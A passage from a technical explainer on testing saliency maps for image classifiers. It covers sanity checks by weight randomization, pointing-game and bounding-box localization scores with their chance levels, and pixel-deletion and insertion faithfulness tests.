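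The exemption applies to a particular layer, so it doesn't cover every map of a ResNet. In an earlier block, more convolutions lie between the feature maps and the score, so the gradient can vary from cell to cell. It can also vary at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which is followed by three dense layers. In these cases, HiResCAM isn't generally guaranteed to show each cell's contribution either. When there are more nonlinear layers between the feature maps and the score, the gradient may change as an activation falls toward zero, so multiplying the present gradient by the activation need not give the cell's contribution.

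Even where the methods agree, they show how much each cell contributed to the score, and a cell can depend on pixels well outside the patch beneath it. A cell over a patch of grass may be active because of the horse standing beside it. The map would then show heat on the grass because that cell raised the score, although painting over that patch might not change the score. Draelos and Carin write that HiResCAM highlights only locations the network used, but this guarantee applies to cells, not to the pixels beneath them.

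### A network that cannot use part of its image

The study by Taimeskhanov and colleagues shows how large both problems can be. In it, Grad-CAM highlighted a strip that the network could not use. The study combines a theorem about a small untrained network with an experiment on a large trained one.

In the theorem's network, one convolutional layer with $V$ filters processes a grayscale image. A ReLU and max pooling follow (max pooling keeps the largest activation in each small block of cells), and then a single linear layer computes the score, with no global average pooling. The weights that connect the lower half of the pooled feature maps to the score are all zero. Every other weight is an independent random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value of the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ is at least

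$$\frac{V - 20}{\sqrt{V}} \, \sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}} \; \frac{\tau^2}{hw} \, \lVert m \rVert_2 .$$

Here $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of the feature maps before pooling, $h'$ and $w'$ are their height and width after pooling, and $\lVert m \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the patch under the filter. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the lower half of the image, where a faithful map would be zero except in a narrow strip near the border.

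The proof follows from Grad-CAM weighting each feature map by the average of its gradients. The upper half contributes enough to keep that average away from zero, and Grad-CAM applies the same weight to the lower half. For any cell with some activation, the weighted sum over feature maps is equally likely to be positive or negative. The ReLU removes the negative results, so the expected value is positive. An active cell in the lower half is therefore wrongly highlighted in about half of all random networks. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work showing that some networks stay close to their starting weights during training, and they also ran an experiment to test trained networks.

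They modified VGG-16 by removing its last pooling step, which left feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. In the first dense layer, they kept all the weights from the bottom nine rows of cells at zero throughout training on ImageNet. Some pixels in the area covered by those rows still affected the score, because they influenced activations higher up. They traced this influence back through the convolutions and found that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24 percent of the image, could not affect the score. The network's top prediction was still correct for 66.5 percent of validation images, compared with 71.5 percent without the restriction.

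Every test image showed an animal in each part of the picture. Each of the 100 images in one set combined the top of one ImageNet photograph with the bottom of another from the same class. The other set had 100 AI-generated pictures of one animal stacked on top of another. Each method's score was the size of its map in the unused zone divided by the size of the whole map, with size measured as the square root of the sum of the squared values. The table gives the average scores.

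| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 0.517 | 0.558 |
| Opti-CAM | 0.327 | 0.320 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| XGradCAM | 0.238 | 0.228 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.227 | 0.216 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.210 | 0.208 |
| Score-CAM | 0.199 | 0.185 |
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 |

Squaring Grad-CAM's score of 0.227 gives about 0.05, which means that on a typical image the unused zone held roughly 5 percent of the map's squared values, not 22.7 percent of its heat. A map with the same value everywhere would score 0.491, or about 24 percent when squared. Grad-CAM's error was therefore moderate, though it varied a lot between images (the standard deviation was 0.134). The images were also a hard test, since they all had an animal where the network could not use it.

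Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients, yet they did only slightly better than Grad-CAM. This suggests that the problem is using a single weight for each feature map, however that weight is computed. XGradCAM and Opti-CAM also use one weight per feature map. XGradCAM adjusts the gradients by the activations before averaging, and Opti-CAM searches for weights that keep the class score high when the map masks the image. Eigen-CAM did worse than a uniform map, which is unsurprising because it ignores the class score.

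HiResCAM scored zero because the gradient is exactly zero in the bottom nine rows of cells. However, its enlarged maps were blank over the bottom 61 percent of the image, although only the bottom 24 percent was unavailable to the network. The fifth row of cells lies over pixel rows 65 to 80, but its activations can depend on pixels as far down as row 170. HiResCAM's maps ended at row 88, so they could never highlight the pixels between rows 88 and 170, which make up more than a third of the image and could affect the score. The most distant of these pixels probably had little effect, but a cell can depend on pixels well outside the patch it covers.

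### Randomizing the weights

Researchers usually don't know in advance which pixels a network can use. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a check that doesn't need this knowledge. Researchers make a map for a trained network, replace the network's weights with random numbers, and make the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't reveal much about what the trained network learned, because the random network has learned nothing. The check exposes methods that behave like edge detectors, which trace the outlines in a photograph without using any network but can still look like convincing explanations.

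"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the weights cumulatively, from the output down toward the image, and in a separate experiment randomized one layer at a time. One network, an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, was randomized in 17 stages. Maps from input gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation did not, even when every weight was random. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the input gradient that discards negative gradients on the way back through each ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map to get finer detail, also failed this test. In one example, the Guided Backpropagation map for a network that estimates a child's age from a hand X-ray was practically indistinguishable from the map for a network with random weights.

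In a companion check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them. The network did no better than chance on new images. Its Grad-CAM maps were more fragmented than those for a network trained on the correct labels, while Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit in pictures of handwritten numbers.

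Grad-CAM passes the weight check because its map depends on the weights in two ways. The layers above the feature maps determine the gradients, and the layers below determine the activations. In the "cat" example, the trained weights were 2 for ears and −1 for muzzles, and the map highlighted the ears. If randomization replaced them with −1 and 2, the weighted sum would be −1 at the ears and 1 at the muzzle, so after the ReLU the map would highlight only the muzzle.

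Later measurements mostly agree. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease, reports the rank correlation between maps before and after randomization on 40 apple images. For Grad-CAM, it was 0.39 with only the classifier randomized and 0.18 with the whole network randomized. For SmoothGrad, it was 0.75 with only the classifier randomized, so much of its map did not depend on what the classifier had learned. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compared maps from trained and fully randomized networks on 565 ImageNet images. Grad-CAM and the input gradient had the similarities closest to zero on convolutional networks, but on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, other methods came closer to zero than Grad-CAM.

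The verdict can depend on how one compares the maps. By structural similarity, Adebayo and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as the maps of the two methods that failed. The group computed this measure in windows only 5 pixels wide, and a map enlarged from a coarse grid is nearly flat in most such windows, which may partly explain the result. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, but the signs of the values had become random, so the method would be judged to pass only if the comparison kept the signs.

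### Objections to the check

Some methods may have failed because of the images in the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. A random network responds to the digit, as a trained one does, because there is nothing else to respond to. Correct maps for both networks therefore highlight the digit, and they match even though the method works correctly. The same could happen with ImageNet photographs, where one object often fills the center.

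Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something conspicuous. They placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name only the one that belonged to a chosen group of five classes. The network reached about 77 percent accuracy. In the examples they present, Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both pictures for a random one. Guided Backpropagation had failed the original check but passed this one, as did the plain input gradient. Yona and Greenfeld didn't test Grad-CAM. They agree that an explanation should depend on the network, but suspect that this requirement is too weak to help anyone choose between methods.

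Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the check for ranking. A method can score well simply by being noisy. Structural similarity contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of two maps within a small window, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero, and so is the similarity. Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration illustrates this. Between input-gradient maps and random noise, the average structural similarity was 0.00027. A "method" that returned fresh noise for every network would therefore do about as well on the check as any method could.

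Noise in individual pixels probably doesn't explain why Grad-CAM passed, because its maps are smooth. Another argument from Binder and colleagues applies more directly to Grad-CAM. Randomizing a network from the top down leaves the lower layers intact at first, so the same places in them stay strongly active. Suppose the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group of the same size. According to a theorem in the paper, the probability that random weights will make the weaker group outweigh a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3 percent. In Grad-CAM, a region where every feature map is near zero, such as empty sky, stays near zero on the map whatever weights the feature maps receive. Some similarity should therefore remain, which may explain part of the 0.39 in the crop study.

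A faithful map should sometimes barely change when a layer is randomized. ResNets have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer and add them back afterwards. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single convolutional layer near the end of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original scores, so the network was still doing much of what it had done before. A method that produced a completely different map would have done better on the randomization check, even though it described the network less accurately.

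Binder and colleagues also compared the randomization check with a test that changes the image instead of the network. They blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the input gradient and Integrated Gradients, although it had done worse than both under randomization. This doesn't settle which test is right, because partly blurred photographs are unusual input for a network, and the result depends on how the image is altered. But the image test at least examines the trained network that people intend to use, not a randomized one. Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomization check as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the map, not to rank methods that pass.

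Small changes to a method can also turn a failed sanity check into a pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) uses the gradients of all the class scores to remove pixels that don't favor the chosen class over the others. The product of gradient and input had done poorly on the checks but passed with this step added. Passing doesn't show that the change improved the maps, though it might have.

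### Why a pass is not enough

The weight check can show that a map depends on the network, but not that it does so in the right way. In the example with activations [3, 3] and gradients [2, 0], suppose that randomizing the last layer changes the gradients to −1 and −3. The average gradient is then −2, and the weighted map is [−6, −6], which the ReLU sets to zero. Grad-CAM clearly passes the check because its map changes from hot everywhere to blank, even though the original map was wrong about the right-hand cell.

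Adebayo and colleagues presented the check as a way to rule methods out before use, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as necessary but not sufficient. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that Grad-CAM passes the check, but in their experiment it highlighted pixels that could not affect the score. They could identify the error because they had built the network and knew which pixels it could not use.

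## What do the pointing game and bounding-box scores measure, and when do they mislead?

Researchers rarely know as much about a network as Taimeskhanov and colleagues did about theirs. But many image collections include boxes or outlines that people drew around the objects, so researchers often grade maps by how well they match those markings. These scores measure localization, though researchers often present them as evidence that one explanation is better than another. They are still widely used. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025), a review of explanation methods for object detectors, includes the two most common ones among its evaluation measures.

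### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game to test whether a map picks out the right object in a crowded scene. For each image, the researchers take a category from its labels, such as "dog", make the map for that category and find the map's highest point. The point is a hit if it lies on any dog in the picture and a miss otherwise. The accuracy for dogs is

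$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}},$$

and the final score is the average over all categories, so a rare category has as much influence as a common one.

The category comes from the labels, so a map can score a hit even if the network would not have recognized the dog. Only the map's hottest point counts, so a map with ninety percent of its heat on the sofa would still score a hit if that point was on the dog.

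The CAM maps in the experiment were only 7 cells across in the shorter dimension, too coarse to place a maximum precisely. To make the comparison fairer, Zhang and colleagues expanded every marked region by a margin of 15 pixels. This hardly changes the target when a dog fills half the picture, but it enlarges a box of 20 by 20 pixels to 50 by 50, more than six times the area.

A point is also likely to land on a dog that fills the picture. Zhang and colleagues therefore reported a second score for a difficult subset, in which the category's marked regions cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. They used boxes for 4,952 images from PASCAL VOC and outlines for 40,137 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 categories.

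Some later papers use the name "pointing game" for other measures. In *Abs-CAM* (2022), it is the share of a map's points that fall inside the box, so a single image can score between 0 and 1. The paper's score of 0.589 for Grad-CAM therefore cannot be compared with scores from the original game.

### Heat inside the box

*Score-CAM* (2019) replaced the single point with the whole map. Its energy-based pointing game, or EPG, adds up the heat inside the object's box and divides it by the total heat. For a map $L$ without negative values and a box $B$,

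$$\text{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j) \in B} L_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)} L_{ij}}.$$

Other papers report the same ratio under different names, such as Content Heatmap and relevance mass accuracy. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) compute relevance mass accuracy with outlines instead of boxes in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*.

Take a map of 4 by 4 cells:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

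Suppose the object's box covers the four cells in the top left. The total heat is 10, and the box holds 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4. The hottest cell is in the box, so the map scores a hit in the pointing game. Its EPG is 4/10 = 0.40. A uniform map, which contains no information about the image, would have an EPG of 4/16 = 0.25, because the box covers a quarter of the image.

A real method's two scores can differ this much. *G-CAME* (2023) tested methods for explaining object detectors, including D-RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the detector's output changes. The hottest point of D-RISE's map was in the correct box 86 percent of the time, but the box held only 18.4 percent of the heat. A map can score this way if it has a peak in the right place and low heat everywhere else, as in the example.

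EPG also depends on how researchers rescale the map. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) uses min-max normalization, which rescales values to between 0 and 1 and is common for display. In the example, subtracting the lowest value, 0.5, from every cell leaves 1.5 and 0.5 inside the box and zeros outside it, so EPG rises from 0.40 to 1.00 although the ranking of the cells is the same. Grad-CAM maps usually contain a zero after the ReLU, so the subtraction doesn't change their EPG. For a method whose maps are positive everywhere, the subtraction raises EPG when it was above the uniform map's score and lowers it when it was below.

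### Overlap between boxes

Another group of scores comes from weakly supervised object localization, the task of finding objects with a network that has learned only from image labels. Researchers rescale the map, keep the cells above a threshold and draw the tightest box around the largest connected group. They then measure the overlap between this box $P$ and the hand-drawn box $B$ by intersection over union (IoU):

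$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap B|}{|P \cup B|}.$$

Box accuracy is usually the share of images with an IoU of at least 0.5. Many papers also required the network to classify the image correctly. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) recommended scoring the map for the correct class whatever the network predicts, because otherwise a better classifier can raise the localization score without better maps.

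*A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out that, with a cutoff of 0.5, boxes with an IoU of 49.9 percent and 1 percent both score zero. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, a reported box accuracy of 98.45 percent made the task look nearly solved, although the IoU was only 73.12 percent. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), an extended version of Choe and colleagues' study, averages the accuracy over cutoffs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 so that the score depends less on one level of precision. It also no longer relies only on the largest connected group, because doing so assumes the object is large.

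Bounding boxes are unnecessary when a dataset has outlines. For such datasets, Choe and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve, as Arun and colleagues did for X-rays.

### A guess at the center

A guess at the middle of the picture often succeeds because photographers tend to center their subjects. Zhang and colleagues tested this guess, and Choe and colleagues tested a heatmap with a round blob in the middle of every image. The table compares both guesses with CAM, in percent. The CAM scores in the pointing game are for GoogLeNet, where Grad-CAM's hottest point would be the same as CAM's. The other CAM scores are averages over three architectures.

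| Images | Score | Central guess | CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, all | Pointing game | 69.5 | 80.8 |
| PASCAL VOC, difficult | Pointing game | 42.6 | 61.9 |
| COCO, all | Pointing game | 27.7 | 41.6 |
| COCO, difficult | Pointing game | 19.4 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet | Box accuracy | 52.5 | 63.5 |
| CUB | Box accuracy | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| OpenImages | Precision-recall area | 45.8 | 59.1 |

On the full PASCAL VOC set, CAM's 80.8 percent is only about 11 points better than a guess that uses neither the image nor the network. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), did worse than the guess, scoring 68.1 percent on an older network. LRP passes the class score back through the network layer by layer. On COCO, where the guess is much less accurate, LRP beat it by about 5 points with the same architecture.

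In Choe and colleagues' experiments on CUB, 66 percent of the networks trained with randomly chosen settings located birds less well than the central blob. The researchers suggest that this is because every image contains a bird. A network that only has to tell species apart can rely on small parts of the bird, and nothing in training teaches it where the bird ends.

EPG has its own chance level, which depends on the size and position of the box. A uniform map scores the box's share of the image, but a map that peaks in the middle can score much higher without using the network. Suppose the box is centered, half as wide as the image and half as tall. A uniform map scores 0.25. If the heat instead falls linearly from the center to zero at the left and right edges, three quarters of it lies in the middle half of the image's width. If it falls in the same way toward the top and bottom, the box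 holds 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56 of the total.

*Score-CAM* tried to limit the problem by excluding images in which the object fills more than half the picture. But a uniform map still scores 45 percent on an image whose box covers 45 percent of it. Grad-CAM averaged 48.1 percent in this test. How good that score is depends on the average box size, which the paper doesn't give.

### Background, parts and shortcuts

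Most objects aren't rectangular, so a box includes some background. A round plate fills about 79 percent of the tightest box around it, and a triangular sail fills half. If a network recognizes sailing boats by the blue of the sea, any heat on the sea inside the box counts as heat on the boat. *Score-CAM* acknowledges that outlines would be more accurate than boxes, and *Playing the network backward* uses outlines for this reason. Even outlines include some background if researchers also allow a tolerance, because a 15-pixel margin around a kite, for example, includes a strip of sky.

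A classifier may also need only part of an object. If a patch of stripes is enough to recognize a zebra, a faithful map highlights that patch, and a box around the patch overlaps poorly with the box around the animal. Zhang and colleagues' results illustrate this for Excitation Backprop, which traces the class score back through connections with positive weights. A contrastive version subtracts the map for "not a zebra" from the map for "zebra", which tends to leave only the most distinctive part.

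On GoogLeNet, the contrastive version scored 85.1 percent in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC, and the plain version scored 79.3 percent. The plain version did better at drawing a box around the main object in ImageNet images, failing on 38.7 percent of them compared with 57.0 percent for the contrastive version. The two tests used different images, but the reversal is what one would expect if the pointing game rewards a precise peak and the box test rewards covering the whole object.

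A map used to cut birds out of photographs should cover the whole bird. Much of the research on weakly supervised localization has tried to make maps spread beyond the most distinctive part, for example by hiding patches of the training images. Arras and colleagues criticize IoU as a measure of explanations because it favors complete coverage, even though the classifier may have used only part of the object. The ratio they prefer requires only that most of the heat be on the object, so a map confined to a zebra's stripes can score 1.

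The scores mislead more seriously when a network relies on evidence outside the object. About a fifth of PASCAL VOC's horse pictures carry a watermark. Suppose the watermark lies outside the horse's box, and a network relies on it when it is present and on the horse otherwise. A method that correctly puts its hottest point on the watermark can then score at most about 80 percent in the pointing game. A method that always highlights the horse scores 100 percent, even though it hides the network's reliance on the watermark.

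Zhang and colleagues show two typical failures of their maps. When the category was "sink", the map peaked on the faucet, and when it was "skis", the map peaked on the ski poles. They attribute these errors to the objects often appearing together in the training images. But if the network did learn to treat a faucet as evidence for a sink, a map that peaks on the faucet is a correct explanation, even though the pointing game counts it as a miss. Arras and colleagues cite further evidence that classifiers depend on context. Some failed to recognize a cow on a beach, and one labeled an empty green hillside "herd of sheep".

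Choe and colleagues proved that thresholding can fail even on a perfect map, in which the heat of each patch is the probability that the image belongs to the class, given what the patch shows. A threshold can separate the object from the background only if every cue on the object indicates the class at least as strongly as every cue in the background. For example, if 90 percent of the water patches in a collection come from pictures of ducks, but only 60 percent of the webbed feet do, because geese and gulls have them too, the map is hotter on the water than on the feet. Any threshold that keeps the feet then also keeps the water.

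A better saliency method can't solve this, because the map is already correct. Choe and colleagues suggest changing the data instead, by adding pictures of ducks with their feet showing and pictures of water without ducks. The second change would make water a weaker predictor of the duck label, so it could improve both the localization score and the classifier.

### Good scores without a good explanation

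The central guess scores fairly well without using the network, and Choe and colleagues' experiments include a much stronger example. They trained a separate network to predict where the object is, using a few labeled images per class (ten for ImageNet and about five for CUB). It reached an average box accuracy of 92.0 percent on CUB, while the best classifier-based method averaged 70.8 percent. On ImageNet the averages were 66.3 and 63.8 percent. The separate network locates birds well, but its maps contain no information about why another network classified a bird as a sparrow.

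Even maps that depend on the classifier can locate objects well when the classifier is poor. *Score-CAM* reports good localization with a weak network and shows an example from a VGG-16 with 22.0 percent accuracy, though the maps became more focused as accuracy improved. Choe and colleagues found that localization often peaked before training had converged. They attributed the early peaks to noise and advised researchers to evaluate the final network rather than the version with the best localization.

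*Playing the network backward* found that, for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the method that located objects best was not the best at identifying the pixels that mattered to the network. On a localization score that was essentially EPG with outlines, the paper's own method scored 0.711 and AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, scored 0.644. To test faithfulness, the researchers changed the pixels that each map ranked highest and recorded how quickly the network's output fell. On this test, where lower is better, AttnLRP scored 6.43 and the new method scored 7.48.

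The paper's method has a temperature setting that controls how sharply it concentrates heat. Around the chosen configuration, the localization score ranged from 0.723 at a low temperature to 0.461 at the standard one, a much larger difference than that between the new method and AttnLRP. The researchers tuned every method on separate validation images, which makes the comparison fairer, but the range shows how much a method can gain from tuning for localization. Sharper maps may score higher by dropping heat from parts of the background that the network did use.

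### How a threshold can decide the ranking

Box accuracy depends on the threshold, and researchers have chosen it in ways that can give opposite results. According to Choe and colleagues, the original CAM paper kept cells above 20 percent of the maximum, while the code for a later method first applied min-max normalization and then kept cells above 20 percent.

In the 4 by 4 example, dividing by the maximum turns the values 2, 1 and 0.5 into 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Every cell exceeds 0.2, so the predicted box covers the whole image. Its IoU with the true box is 4/16 = 0.25, which counts as a failure. Min-max normalization turns the same values into 1, 0.33 and 0. Only the two highest-valued cells exceed 0.2, and a box around them has an IoU of 2/4 = 0.5, which counts as a success. Dividing by the maximum and raising the threshold to 0.3 would also have succeeded.

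Choe and colleagues argue that choices of this kind helped create several years of apparent progress. One paper had reported localization accuracy of 62.3 percent on CUB, compared with 49.4 for CAM, and 48.7 percent on ImageNet, compared with 43.6 for CAM. These scores count a box only if the image is also classified correctly. Choe and colleagues reran CAM and five later methods on three datasets and three architectures. They gave every method the same number of labeled images for choosing its settings and scored its boxes at the threshold that gave the best result. On average, the best of the five scored 0.2 percentage points higher than CAM, and the worst scored 1.1 points lower.

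Their examples show why a fixed threshold can favor a later method. The CAM map for a duck has a sharp peak on the face, while methods that hide parts of the image during training spread more heat over the body. At the same threshold, the spread-out map gives a larger box, which may fit the duck better. With a lower threshold, CAM's box grows too, and the advantage mostly disappears. The threshold probably wasn't the only cause of the earlier gains, since the papers also used different training settings and amounts of labeled data for tuning.

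Some versions of the pointing game also use a threshold. In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019) used a stricter version that counts every point above a threshold, because earlier work had found the original too forgiving. Guided Grad-CAM had the highest accuracy when the threshold admitted fewer than 67 percent of the map's positive points, and their own method did when it admitted more. A paper that reported only one threshold could therefore have ranked either method first.

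Even the original pointing game needs a rule for when several pixels tie for hottest. KernelSHAP gives every pixel in an image segment the same value, and it had the highest pointing-game score in *Playing the network backward*, at 96.1 percent. The scoring rule counted a hit if any pixel of the hottest segment was on the object, so a segment that mostly covered the background could count as a hit. When the researchers instead drew one pixel at random from the hottest segment, KernelSHAP scored lower than a variant of the paper's own method.

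### When the evidence is known to lie in the box

Localization scores are far more informative when researchers know where the evidence must be. Arras and colleagues built a test that meets this condition from computer-rendered scenes. Each of the 10,000 images shows 3 to 10 simple solids, such as cubes and spheres, at random places on a plain gray surface, and the network answers questions about them. For example, a question about the color of the only small sphere has one target, and the target's exact outline is known because a program made the scene.

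This design avoids several problems with photographs. The surface looks the same in every image, so it gives no clue to the answer. Objects are placed at random, which makes guessing the center much less useful, and an outline leaves out the background that a box would include. Two questions about the same image can also have different targets, so a map that only highlights whatever stands out cannot be right for both. The test has 39,761 questions with a single target and 100,000 more complex ones, which may involve several objects.

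The test doesn't guarantee that the network used only the target. The network could identify the small sphere partly by ruling out the other objects, and a faithful map might then give those objects some heat. Good performance on gray scenes with a few solids also may not carry over to photographs. Still, heat on the empty surface in these scenes is much stronger evidence of a bad map than heat on the grass around a horse in a photograph.

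Arras and colleagues also prefer such scores to tests that delete pixels or randomize weights, because the image and the network stay unchanged. Localization scores also take little compute. Once the map exists, EPG takes a few additions, whereas a test that deletes an image one percent at a time, as in *Score-CAM*, runs the network about a hundred times.

On ordinary photographs, an unusually low score can still be a useful warning. If the maps for horses fall outside the box far more often than the maps for cows, a researcher should look at the horse pictures. The map may be wrong, or the classifier may be relying on a watermark, and covering the highlighted area would help show which.

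### What a report should state

Published scores for the same methods vary enough between papers to change the conclusion. In Score-CAM's own paper, Score-CAM had an EPG of 63.7 percent and Grad-CAM 48.1 percent on 500 ImageNet images, a lead of 15.6 points. *IS-CAM* (2020), also using VGG-16, compared them on 2,000 random ImageNet images and obtained 43.07 and 42.69 percent, a lead of 0.4 points. In *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, the lead was 3.4 points on 1,000 images. The Score-CAM paper left out the largest objects, but that should have lowered the scores relative to a random sample, so it doesn't explain why they were higher. Without more detail about the images and how the maps were processed, readers can't tell which lead to expect on their own data.

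A report should therefore give the chance level for its own images. For the pointing game, this means the score of a guess at the center. For EPG, it means the scores of a uniform map and of one that peaks in the middle. If $a$ is the box's share of the image, one simple correction is

$$\frac{\text{EPG} - a}{1 - a},$$

which is 0 for a uniform map and 1 when all the heat is in the box. In the 4 by 4 example, it turns 0.40 into 0.20. The correction doesn't account for central objects, so the map that peaks in the middle is still necessary as a comparison.

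The report should also describe the sizes of the boxes and give separate scores for small and large objects, because a method may get most of its average score from images where almost any point would be a hit. It should list the tolerance and image size next to these scores, since 15 pixels is a wide margin around a small object in a small image. Readers also need the pointing game's rule for ties, the threshold and normalization used for box accuracy, and how the researchers chose that threshold and normalization.

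Results by class matter because an average can hide a shortcut. PASCAL VOC has 20 categories. If a method scores 85 percent on 19 of them and 45 percent on horses, the average is 83 percent, only two points lower, and probably no one would discover the watermark from that drop.

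## How can faithfulness be tested more directly?

To find out whether a network recognizes trams by their overhead wires, researchers can paint out the wires and see whether the tram score falls. Most faithfulness tests do this systematically, changing pixels in the order the map ranks them and recording the network's response. A few tests instead alter the network, so that researchers know in advance which parts of the image can affect the output.

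### Deleting and inserting pixels

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two tests, deletion and insertion, as an alternative to comparing maps with bounding boxes. That comparison penalizes a correct map when the network relies on the background.

The deletion test starts with the intact image and the probability the network gives its predicted class. Researchers set the pixels that the explanation map ranks highest to a constant value, run the network again and record the new probability. They repeat this with the next pixels in the ranking until none remain. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed. A lower score is better because a faithful map gives the highest ranks to the pixels that matter most, so the probability falls early.

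Suppose that removing a quarter of the pixels at a time gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With straight lines between the points, the area is

$$0.25 \times \left( \frac{0.9 + 0.1}{2} + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 \right) = 0.325.$$

If a second map for the same network and image gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its area is 0.55. The first map was better at finding the pixels the network needed.

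Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels, highest-ranked first. A larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues started from a blurred image because restoring pixels on a plain canvas creates sharp edges, and the classifier might mistake an oval patch for a balloon. They didn't use blur for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. The table gives their average scores on ImageNet.

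| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.109 | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.116 | 0.662 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.101 | 0.694 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.727 | 0.666 |

RISE, the group's own method, did best on every measure. It runs the network on thousands of randomly masked copies of the image and averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability the network gave that copy. The tests also hide parts of the image and record the class probability, so they probably suit RISE better than Grad-CAM, which explains the raw class score.

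### Removing whole regions

Deleting a single pixel from a patch of fur changes little, because its neighbors carry nearly the same information. *IROF* (iterative removal of features; Rieger and Hansen, 2020) therefore removes whole regions. It divides the image into segments of similar color, about 300 in the paper's experiments, and ranks them by average heat. It then replaces the segments one by one with the mean color of the dataset and divides the class probability after each replacement by the original probability. The score is the area *above* the resulting curve, averaged over images, so higher is better. If the probabilities in the first example came from removing segments, dividing them by 0.9 would give an area of 0.36 below the curve and an IROF score of 0.64.

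Deletion and IROF can rank methods differently. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) explains that a method that finds a few pixels whose removal disrupts the network's prediction may do well on deletion and poorly on IROF, while one that finds the right region may do the reverse. Grad-CAM's coarse maps are better suited to finding regions. Among the five methods whose scores Rieger and Hansen list, Grad-CAM came first on four of five ImageNet networks.

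### What replaces a removed pixel

Tests that remove pixels must fill the gaps with something, and no fill is neutral. A network processes black, gray, noise and blur as image content, so the choice of fill can reverse a result. Rieger and Hansen compared removing pixels in Grad-CAM's order with removing them at random, using 50 images and a ResNet101. When they filled the removed pixels with the mean color, Grad-CAM's order did clearly more damage than random removal (t = 3.26). When they used black, random removal did more damage (t = −1.75), though that difference was not statistically significant. Random removal scatters black pixels across the whole image, while Grad-CAM's top pixels form a few blobs, so the black test may partly have measured the network's sensitivity to speckle.

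Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined such choices on a small network trained on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. They removed up to 100 pixels, one at a time, and averaged the drop in probability. The product of gradient and input ranked first when they replaced pixels with the mean color, but a version of SHAP ranked first when they used random colors.

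They also removed the *least* important pixels first, which should leave the output almost unchanged if the map is good. This nearly reversed the ranking of the methods. An edge detector, which ignores the network, was among the best, and the product of gradient and input was the worst. Edge detectors give low ranks to large areas of even color, such as sky, and replacing those areas with the mean color removes little that a classifier needs.

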